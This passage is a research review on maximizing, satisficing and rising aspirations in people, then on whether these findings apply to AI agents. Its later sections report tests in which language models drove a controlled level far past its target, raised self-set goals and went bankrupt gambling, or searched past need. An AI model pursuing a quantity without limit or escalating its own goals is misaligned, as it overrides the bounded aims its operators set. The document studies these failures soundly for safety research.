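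A score can be stable without reflecting a single trait. The scale's internal consistency, which measures how closely people's answers to its different statements are related, was only 0.71 in the original samples, lower than the correlations over time. This can happen when a score adds up several lasting habits. A student who always has trouble buying gifts and always changes radio stations will get a similar score each time, even if the two habits are unrelated.

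Correlations over time also can't show whether everyone is changing in the same direction. If every student's score fell by one point, the correlation between the old and new scores would still be perfect. In *Choosing to be happy*, which used surveys of a large national sample, older adults reported less maximizing than younger ones, and less maximizing was associated with better emotional well-being two years later. People may satisfice more as they age, or these older adults may belong to a generation that always satisficed more.

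Most of the scales rest on the assumption that people who maximize in one part of life do so in others. An internal consistency of 0.71 for 13 statements implies an average correlation of only about 0.16 between any two of them. Single answers are unreliable, so that figure understates how far habits carry over from one area to another, such as from clothes to jobs. But the low correlation is still a reason to doubt that someone who compares every hotel will approach marriage the same way. Mikkelson and Pauley built a separate scale for romantic relationships in 2013 and found that high scorers were less satisfied with their relationships and less invested in them. Cheek and Schwartz think that maximizers probably maximize in more areas than satisficers do, but leave open how general the tendency is.

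Experiments show that the tendency to maximize also depends on the situation. In *The maximizing mindset* (2014), Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese prompted people to compare options and aim for the best. This increased regret and dissatisfaction and made people more likely to return or switch products, but only if they learned that they hadn't got the best. Because Ma and Roese created the mindset themselves, their results are better evidence than the surveys that aiming for the best can cause regret. The results may also explain why high standards alone seem harmless in the surveys, since people who meet their standards have nothing to regret.

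The maximizing mindset can carry over from one matter to another. TherapyToronto's *Are you a high achiever* (2014), a press report, describes an experiment in which researchers gave people false results from a computer game. Those told that their intelligence was below average regretted their choice of a backpack more than those told that they were in the top 10 percent. Bad news could increase regret just by spoiling someone's mood, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about maximizing.

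Maximizing could be both a lasting trait and a temporary mindset. Some people may enter the mindset more often than others, and their maximization scores may measure how often. But if an experimenter can induce it in a single session, a person with a low score may still maximize when a shop advertises the best product on the market.

A satisficer's standards could rise even if her score on a questionnaire about satisficing stayed the same. Schwartz and colleagues note that a satisficer who happens to come across something better will switch to it, and so "often moves in the direction of maximization" without intending to. If she then treats the better product as the minimum she will accept, her aspiration level has risen.

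## Do people want more as they get more?

The common belief that the more we get, the more we want combines three claims: that our pleasure in what we have fades, that our standard of "enough" rises, and that we strive harder. Suppose a woman moves from a damp flat to a dry one. After a year she may no longer notice the dry walls, she may think a decent home needs a garden, and she may be working extra shifts to pay for one. Any of these can happen without the others. She can stop noticing the walls and want nothing more, or want a garden and do nothing about it because she could never afford one.

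Each claim needs its own measurement. To find out whether pleasure fades, researchers have to ask people how they feel at different times after a gain and compare their answers with those of similar people who didn't get it. To find out whether the standard rises, they have to ask what people would count as enough before and after the gain. To measure striving, they need records of how much people work, save or invest. Questions about satisfaction don't separate the first two claims. If the woman rates her flat 9 after the move and 7 a year later, she may enjoy it less, or she may be judging it by a higher standard.

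People's satisfaction with some gains fades, but often not completely. The income people say is enough rises with their actual income, but by less. There is little evidence that people generally strive harder once they have more.

### Lottery winners

Psychologists call the fading of pleasure hedonic adaptation. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared it to a treadmill, on which people keep moving but get no happier. A small 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman became the best-known evidence for the idea. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference in past, present or expected future happiness.

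With so few people, the study could have missed a large effect. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the study's result to a gain of 0.014 standard deviations in happiness per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize, about $1.2 million in 2011 prices, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 standard deviations to a gain of 0.7. The study also drew its comparison group from phone books rather than from the lottery's players, who may differ from other people.

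Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draw. They compared only players who had had the same chances of winning, such as a large winner and non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month, so luck decided who got more. They also published the plan for their main analyses in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that gave striking results.

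| Measure | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Winning a prize has a small but lasting effect on life satisfaction. A prize of $500,000 would raise it by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was no smaller for players who had won at least 11 years earlier than for the others. This rules out complete adaptation in how people judge their lives, but an early surge of joy may have faded before the survey, since nobody answered it within five years of winning.

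The results for happiness are less clear. The estimate is almost the same as the one from 1978, and neither differs significantly from zero. Winners may judge their lives to be better without feeling much better from day to day. Their satisfaction with their finances did seem to decline over time, but this may be because they gradually spent their prizes.

People may adapt more fully to ordinary changes in income than to lottery prizes. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2010) followed people in Germany and found that the effect of a change in income on their happiness disappeared within four years. But a pay rise, unlike a lottery prize, often comes with a harder job or longer hours.

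### What people call enough

In the early 1970s, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag began asking people which incomes they would call bad, sufficient or good for their own household. People with higher incomes named higher amounts. He estimated that when a person's income was 10 percent higher, the income they considered necessary was typically about 6 percent higher. He called this preference drift.

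If the standard rises by less than income does, a person can catch up with it. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a month and would call $2,500 enough. If she then earns $2,500, van Praag's figure implies that she will call about $2,860 enough. If she reaches that, her standard rises to about $3,100. Each rise is smaller than the last, and she finally has enough at about $3,490, almost $1,000 more than she first thought she needed.

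Other people's incomes also affect what people consider enough. In a Swiss survey, Alois Stutzer (2004) found that people who earned more named a higher income as sufficient, as did people who lived in richer communities. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives. John Knight and Ramani Gunatilaka (2012) found a similar pattern in rural China, where they asked households for the minimum income they needed. They called this a partial treadmill because higher incomes still left people better off on balance.

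Comparison with neighbours can keep the standard out of reach. Suppose the woman's standard rises by 6 percent when her own income rises by 10 percent, and by another 4 percent when her neighbours' incomes rise by 10 percent. She comes closer to having enough if she alone gets a 10 percent raise, but if everyone gets one, her standard rises as fast as her income. Some economists explain the Easterlin paradox this way. Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, although Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer.

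These surveys don't prove that getting more makes people want more. A family may need more money first, perhaps because a child is ill, and look for better-paid work as a result. A person in a rich town may also need a higher income to maintain the same standard of living, because rents are higher there. A study that asked lottery winners and comparable players what income they would call sufficient could rule out the first explanation.

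### New houses for slum families

An experiment in Latin America provides evidence on all three claims. TECHO, a charity, builds simple houses for very poor families, and in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay it chose the families by lottery within each settlement. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) followed 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements. Most had been living in shelters of cardboard, tin and plastic with dirt floors.

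A TECHO house is a single 18-square-metre unit with insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, of which the family pays a tenth. TECHO offered houses to 57 percent of the households. More than 85 percent of those received one, and the rest could not afford their share. Galiani and colleagues still counted the rest with the families offered a house, which keeps the comparison random but slightly understates the effect of living in one.

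The charity couldn't build everywhere at once, so it built the houses in two phases. When interviewers returned, families in some settlements had had their houses for 16 months on average, and families in others for 24. The table shows how many more families were satisfied among those offered a house than among those who weren't.

| Satisfied with | Families not offered a house | Difference after 16 months | Difference after 24 months |
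|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | +20 points | +8 points |
| Floor | 37% | +20 points | +15 points |
| Walls | 30% | +29 points | +13 points |
| Roof | 32% | +29 points | +17 points |
| Protection from rain | 29% | +25 points | +13 points |

About 60 percent of the gain in life satisfaction was gone eight months later. This is evidence against the view of some psychologists that people don't adapt to improvements in basic necessities such as shelter. But the remaining gain was large for people this poor. Measured on a finer scale, it equalled the difference in satisfaction between slum dwellers whose monthly incomes differed by about $125 per person, when the average was $55.

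Satisfaction with quality of life also rose among the families who lost the lottery, from about a quarter of them before the programme to 53 percent at the later survey. Without this comparison group, the researchers would have credited the houses with more than twice their actual effect. Some of the rise comes from counting 84 missing answers in El Salvador as "satisfied". Without those answers, the gain from a house is 26 points after 16 months, and about 63 percent of it fades.

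The evidence that the gain faded is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Families were chosen at random to get a house, but the order of the settlements was not random, and no family answered at both 16 and 24 months. The comparison is still reasonable because the two groups of settlements were similar beforehand. The houses also seem to have stayed in good condition, although the walls showed slight wear and satisfaction with the walls fell most.

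Data from two points in time also can't show how far the gain will eventually fall. It may have levelled off at 8 points, but if families keep losing 60 percent of the remaining gain every eight months, about 3 points will be left after 32 months and 1 after 40.

### Did the families want more?

In a second paper, *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) examined what the same households wanted next. Interviewers asked people which option they would pick if they had to choose now: stay as they were, stay in the slum with a better house and their own land, move to another slum, or move out of the slums to a better house with land.

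The families with new houses were as likely to want better housing afterwards as before. They didn't invest more in their homes, and their incomes, savings and working hours were no higher than those of the other families. So their satisfaction faded without any visible increase in effort.

It is less certain that their standard stayed the same. A family that used to want a solid roof, and now has one but wants a kitchen, would say both times that it wants a better house. If standards had stayed fixed, fewer families should have wanted a better house after getting one. But the better-house option also included owning the land, which the programme didn't provide. And only about 13 percent of households had wanted to improve their homes at the start, so that share could not have fallen much.

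Their neighbours seem to have changed more. In urban slums, after 16 months, families without a new house were 56 percent more likely than rehoused families to want to improve their housing within the slum. By 24 months, this difference had disappeared. The neighbours had not invested in their homes in the meantime, so improvements already made do not explain their loss of interest.

This looks like an example of Simon's principle, with aspirations rising when people see something better and falling when they can't get it. But the neighbours were also 23 percent less likely than the rehoused families to want a better house outside the slum, so part of the difference may be in where people hoped to live rather than how well they hoped to live.

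These families are a poor guide to what people do when they can afford more. Nearly all of those who wanted better housing said they lacked the money. The families also got their houses by luck, and the early laboratory work on aspiration levels suggests that people raise their goals mainly after successes they credit to themselves.

### When does wanting more lead to more effort?

The economists Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray (2017) developed a model in which a higher aspiration can increase or reduce effort. A parent divides her wealth between spending now and investing for the next generation. She values the next generation's wealth and gets an extra reward if it exceeds her aspiration. Her aspiration depends on her own wealth and on what she sees around her.

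In a simplified version, a parent with no aspiration would save 10 a year. Saving *k* lowers her well-being by (*k* − 10)², and reaching her aspiration raises it by 100.

| Saving needed to reach the aspiration | Cost of saving that much | What she saves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Not needed | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 18 | 64 | 18 |
| 22 | 144 | 10 |

An aspiration she would reach anyway has no effect. A moderately higher one makes her save more. If reaching it requires her to save more than 20, the reward is no longer worth the cost, and she saves only as much as she would without the aspiration. In Genicot and Ray's own model, the reward grows with the amount by which she exceeds her aspiration, but she similarly gives up once the aspiration is too high.

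Getting richer makes this parent strive harder only if her aspiration moves ahead of her wealth, but not too far ahead. If her wealth overtakes her aspiration, she goes back to her ordinary rate of saving. If her neighbours grow rich much faster than she does, she may give up. The same economic growth can therefore encourage some families and discourage others.

Galiani and colleagues think the difference between urban and rural slums supports the model. Rural families were poorer and had worse houses, so a TECHO house next door was further above what they had and didn't raise their aspirations. But cities differ from the countryside in many other ways. The model also predicts that moderate aspirations encourage investment, but the urban neighbours' aspirations didn't lead to any.

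In *Aspirations and Financial Decisions*, McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang tested the danger of aiming too high through a randomized experiment with poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines. They led some of the entrepreneurs to set more ambitious savings goals, and nearly all of this group fell far short. Two years later, the group had saved no more than the others, had borrowed less, had invested less in their businesses, and felt less in control of their lives. In the simplified model, raising the saving that an aspiration requires from 18 to 22 similarly cuts the parent's actual saving from 18 to 10.

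The experiment that raised entrepreneurs' goals did not first make them richer, so it doesn't show how success affects effort. Swedish lottery players provide better evidence. Lindqvist and colleagues summarize earlier research by the same group, which found that winners worked slightly less for many years and spent their prizes slowly. If their wants had grown faster than their wealth, they would have had a reason to work more. But winners receive their prizes whether or not they work, whereas success in a career may also make further effort more rewarding.

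### Unlimited wants

Economics textbooks often assume that people's wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world. Bain explains in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) that he and Bongiorno used a lottery so that people wouldn't think about the long hours, risks or crimes it might take to get that much money.

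Only a minority had unlimited wants by this measure. According to the University of Exeter, most people in 86 percent of the countries thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million or less, and in some countries $1 million was enough. These figures are rough because each prize was ten times the one below it, so someone who wanted $3 million had to pick $1 million or $10 million.

The larger prizes cost nothing extra, so someone who always prefers more money, even slightly, should take the $100 billion, just as Simon's seller takes the highest of several offers that arrive together. People who turned it down may regard everything above some amount as equally good, or they may think great wealth would bring trouble. But the question was about an ideal life, which encourages people to name an amount that would be enough. They might have accepted more if someone had really offered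 it. Offering real money would also be a better test of greed, because people may not like to admit to greed in a survey.

The study also can't show whether people would name the same amount after getting richer. Most of those who named $10 million or less presumably had far less than that, and the sum may look different to someone who already has it. Their standard could rise later, as van Praag's surveys suggest it would. To find out, researchers would have to ask people the same question before and after they became much richer.

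## Which of these findings apply to artificial agents?

People's restraint and their growing wants both have causes that an artificial agent may lack. Whether these findings apply to an agent depends largely on how it came to choose as it does.

For some programs, a programmer writes an aspiration level, or a rule for calculating one, into the code. The mathematics of search applies directly to these programs, and human psychology hardly matters. Other agents try actions, receive a numerical reward for each result, and adjust to get higher rewards, so their aims depend on what the reward measures.

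Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict human writing. Their developers then usually train them further, partly on reward. A language model may reproduce a human habit because the habit is common in text, but researchers have to test each habit separately rather than assume this. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compared language models with human records in repeated decisions with feedback and found that the models were poor stand-ins for people.

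### Restraint that comes from scarcity

People satisfice partly because their attention and knowledge are limited, which is the main obstacle to applying these findings to artificial agents. The New York students who chose among forty sums settled for less than the best because each sum took effort to work out. A spreadsheet can compute all forty at once and pick the highest. The students would have liked to do the same, since a higher sum meant more money, so their choices are weak evidence about a system that can compute sums easily.

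Language models already do better than people at some simple tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and must learn which ones pay off. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, o4-mini and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all scored significantly higher than people. The models learned faster from results and stuck more consistently to whichever deck looked best.

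Uncertainty and intractability limit artificial agents too. No machine can work through every possible game of chess or list everything a competitor might do next year. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) therefore proposes agents that plan until the gain from more planning would be worth less than the computation it takes. But such an agent is still a maximizer that takes computation into account, and it plans for longer when computing gets cheaper. Intractability forces every agent to stop searching somewhere, but it doesn't make the agent stop early or keep the same stopping point when it gets more computing power.

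### What each mechanism needs

An agent's threshold rises when search takes fewer resources only if the agent weighs those resources against what it may find. A program that computes a reservation value does this by definition, but one with a fixed threshold of $15,000 does not. Training on reward favors this weighing if each step of search lowers the agent's reward.

An agent's aspirations can follow its own results only if it has a stored standard and a rule for changing it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a program that explores rarely tried options until one meets its standard, then sticks with that option. If no option can meet the standard, the program never stops exploring. Designers therefore have a practical reason to let the standard adjust to what the program observes. An adjustable standard could also rise, but a designer who only wanted to prevent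 endless exploration could let it fall and never rise.

Many agents are trained by comparing each reward with an average of earlier ones. In the standard methods, this average only steadies the learning, even though it resembles a moving aspiration level. Raising it by 10 would make learning noisier without changing, on average, which actions the agent comes to prefer.

A language model answering a question usually can't compare itself with rivals because it doesn't see their results, but its developers do. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank models, become part of what shapes the models, because the best scorers survive. Social aspirations and selection can therefore affect a model through the company that makes it. These pressures favour unlimited effort only if the tests reward it, and a test that penalized excess would favour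 restraint.

When an agent meets one goal, it can use the spare resources for another, provided the resources can be moved and the other goal isn't yet satisfied. This doesn't depend on human psychology, so it applies to every kind of agent. Suppose a company tells a program to deliver parcels within two days and otherwise to cut costs as far as possible. If faster vans make the deadline easy to meet, the program can use all the spare time to cut costs, much as Baumol's firm spends its spare profit on growth.

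Anyone who can see an agent's results and would benefit from a higher target can raise the target after the agent succeeds, whether the agent is a person or a program. A manager whose program handles 1,000 complaints a day can demand 1,200 tomorrow, whatever the program's own aim. Managers whose bonus targets rise after good results learn to hold back, and whether a program would do the same depends on its training. If its reward covers only one target period at a time, it gains nothing by holding back.

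None of the tests described here shows that a current system feels pleasure that can fade, but some agents are trained with a rough counterpart. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that researchers have added rewards for novelty and surprise to agents' training. Such a reward shrinks as the agent gets used to a place, which gives it a reason to move on. However, designers choose whether to include this reward.

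### Holding a level steady

The most direct test of whether language models can keep to a limited aim is *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had to keep a simulated body's internal level near a target. In each of 100 steps, the model saw the current level and its recent rewards, and replied with a whole number to add. It couldn't subtract, but random changes lowered the level by 1 a step on average. A deviation of up to 10 carried no penalty. Beyond that, the model lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. It also earned a point for each unit it added.

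In ten games each, both models mostly succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, they often drove one far above its target. The table shows three games by GPT-4o mini in which the target for each level was 100.

| What happened to the second level | Excess over target at step 100 |
|---|---|
| Stayed near the target for about 40 steps, then climbed | 227 |
| Climbed from step 67, as the model kept adding 5 | 131 |
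| Climbed in bursts from step 8 and was 301 over by step 30, then rose ever faster as the model added 15, then 20, then 25 and so on | 10,978 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer, but the model wasn't maximizing its total reward. In step 98 of the third game, it earned 320 points for adding 320 units but lost more than 106,000 points for the excess. The rewards appeared separately, without a total, so the model may have pursued one number and ignored the others.

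Another test had no upper limit on either goal, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku could divide 10 units between the two goals at each step. In one game, it gave all 10 to the first goal from step 11 on and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A good maximizer would have switched to the second goal, where by the end the same 10 units would have been worth nearly seven times as much.

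Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that models imitate their own recent answers. This fits the third game in the table well, because a text predictor would tend to continue the pattern 15, 20, 25, 30 whatever the numbers meant. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may also have contributed, because the models earned points for every unit they added. The test therefore didn't measure only whether they could hold a level. Repeating it without the reward for adding units would show how much that reward mattered.

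In a companion post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write of the models that "once they flip, they usually do not recover". Full recovery was often impossible because the excess wore off at only 1 a step, so an excess of 227 would take about 227 steps to clear. The models could still have stopped adding units, but they frequently didn't.

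The researchers chose these games to illustrate failures and gave no overall failure rates. Both models were small, and newer ones have since replaced them. The results show that a language model can understand a target, hold it for dozens of steps and then lose it, but not how often current models do so.

Fine-tuning and checking can help a language model keep a quantity near its target. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a small fine-tuned model that controlled a simulated temperature while a second agent checked its work. In 30 random test cases, the temperature settled within 2 degrees of the 25°C target in at most 100 steps. One example, which began at 42°C, ran for 500 steps without overshooting. Without fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was only 39.5 percent. This system had a single target, which the models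 in *BioBlue* could also handle, so the harder problem of several targets remains open.

### Knowing when to stop

A satisficer should do less work when the standard is looser. *SimulCost* (2026) tested this in language models using physics simulations, where a finer calculation is more accurate but takes more computation. The models often used far finer calculations than the task required, and on average they were less efficient when the accuracy requirement was loose than when it was strict.

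Some of this seems to be habit, with the models relying on a default from their training data instead of assessing what would be good enough for the task. For one numerical setting, Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 in all 134 of its cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 117, although the reference value was 1.0 for 87 percent of the questions.

Researchers have also tested agents that search for information before they answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely stopped searching even when they judged the search useless. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stopped indiscriminately when allowed to stop. When given a limited number of searches, they answered at the limit, and changing the limit changed when they answered. Only the larger Qwen3-32B, when told the stopping rule, partly followed its own judgments.

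When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had a backup search tool, they switched to it at the first useless result. They used their judgments of the results to decide where to search but not whether to continue. A budget therefore limits how much such an agent searches but doesn't give it a standard for deciding when it has enough.

Agents can also stop too soon. *HALT* (2026) used a separate model to check whether an agent had found evidence for every part of a question. An agent with 7 billion parameters stopped before it had done so on 51, 64 and 79 percent of the questions in three collections. An agent with 3 billion parameters kept searching after it had found the evidence, and the researchers could cut its search short without harm. These results don't show a general tendency to stop too early or too late. The percentages also depend on the checking model, which may have missed some evidence.

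Newer models may be better at judging when they have enough information to stop. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measured how ready Alibaba's Qwen models were to end an investigation of a database after different numbers of turns. Readiness rose steadily in Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next but fluctuated in the older Qwen2.5. A model that stops when it has enough information would be expected to show a steady rise, but so would a model that simply counted turns.

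There is also some evidence that language models search in human-like ways. People trying to name as many animals as they can tend to list several of one kind, such as pets, before moving on to another. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) found "striking parallels" between people and fairly small language models in how they switch between continuing with a group and looking for a new one. But this similarity doesn't show that the models settle for a good-enough option as people do.

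### Goals that models set for themselves

If language models have picked up the human tendency to raise targets, they should show it when they set their own. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. In one game, a model could leave with its money or choose among three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The prompt asked the model to set its own profit goal, told it to maximize its reward, did both, or did neither. Each version of the prompt covered 2,400 games.

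| | No goal-setting | Goal-setting |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | 18.6–18.8% | 35.7–35.8% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 47.8–49.8% |
| Share of the riskiest gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |

The ranges cover prompts with and without the instruction to maximize, because that instruction made almost no difference to bankruptcy. A maximizer of expected money would leave at once. A model that has $100 and aims for $150 can't reach its goal by leaving, so it has to gamble. The target can therefore explain much of the extra risk. The person DellaVigna and LiCalzi describe also gambles when she is below her aspiration. Selten's participants took steadier risks when they set goals, but their goals included surviving a crisis.

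The raised targets are harder to explain. Counting only goals that the models stated outright, Lee and colleagues found that the models raised their targets in 25 to 37 percent of games with the goal-setting prompt and almost never without it. But the count includes any rise during a game, whether it followed a win or a loss, so it doesn't show that success raised the target. It also leaves out how often the models lowered their targets, which we would need to know to test for ratcheting.

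Being able to revise a choice also mattered in a second game, a simulated slot machine. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it chose its bet once and kept it, but in 85 percent when it could choose again each round under the same $70 limit. With a fixed bet, it usually quit after its first loss. The result is about bets rather than aspirations, but it gives some reason to fix a model's limits before it starts.

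Molinaro and colleagues found nearly the opposite of growing ambition in a game with no money at stake. Players chose which of six potions to brew, then tried to find its recipe. The researchers compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. People gradually learned several recipes, although they earned nothing extra for it. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 preferred easy potions more than people did and were more likely to repeat their last choice.

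GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people when players chose which potions to brew, but did worse on a surprise test of all six. A player who keeps brewing one known potion never fails but knows only one of the six recipes. This looks like satisficing, but it is also the best way to maximize the number of successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and came closest to people, so the result doesn't apply to all language models. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't change GPT-5's choice of goals much.

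Two other studies also suggest that models choose goals differently from people. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that had to invent its own tasks kept repeating them, and its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares tasks invented by people and by language models, stresses that people's goals express lasting personal values such as security or achievement. If a model's goals depend mainly on its prompt, the prompt may be a better guide to whether those goals will grow than anything known about people.

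### What designers borrow

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have developed agents that work toward an aspiration instead of maximizing a reward. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent is given a set of acceptable values for several measures, which it never combines into a single score. Simon's job seeker similarly has separate minimums. But the agent's set is bounded, so a result can be too high as well as too low, whereas Simon's house seller has no upper limit on the price he will accept. The agent also only has to meet its aspiration on average, so an even chance of 0 or 200 would satisfy a target of 100. It needs further safety criteria to choose between such a gamble and a steady result. The design thus takes the form of its goals from human satisficing, but doesn't depend on evidence that people's aspirations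 stay fixed.

Pihlakas and colleagues draw on biology instead. A body needs heat to keep its temperature within a range, but too much heat harms it. They argue that goals of this kind give an agent less reason to go to extremes. They also suggest training language models on rewards that grow ever more slowly, so that neglecting one goal for another is no longer worthwhile. The training matters because the models in their tests could see such rewards during the game and still failed.

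### Which lessons carry over?

A lesson counts as supported here if it follows from how an agent works or if a direct test shows it. It counts as plausible if the conditions it depends on seem common but nobody has tested it properly.

| Lesson | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that computes its threshold from search costs becomes choosier as search gets cheaper | Supported | Follows from the calculation |
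| Resources freed by a met goal go to any goal without a limit | Supported | Needs only resources that can move |
| Stating a target doesn't ensure that a language model will hold it | Supported | Seen in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, though not measured in current models |
| Owners will raise an agent's targets after success | Plausible | Firms sometimes do this to managers |
| Competition between developers will favour agents that do more | Plausible | Depends on what tests and customers reward |
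| Language models will raise their own targets after success | Plausible | Six models often raised self-set goals in 2025, but not necessarily after success |
| Machines will stop at "good enough" because people do | Unsupported | People's reasons for stopping include limits that machines may not share |
| Machines will seek more because their pleasure fades | Unsupported | No test shows a pleasure that could fade |
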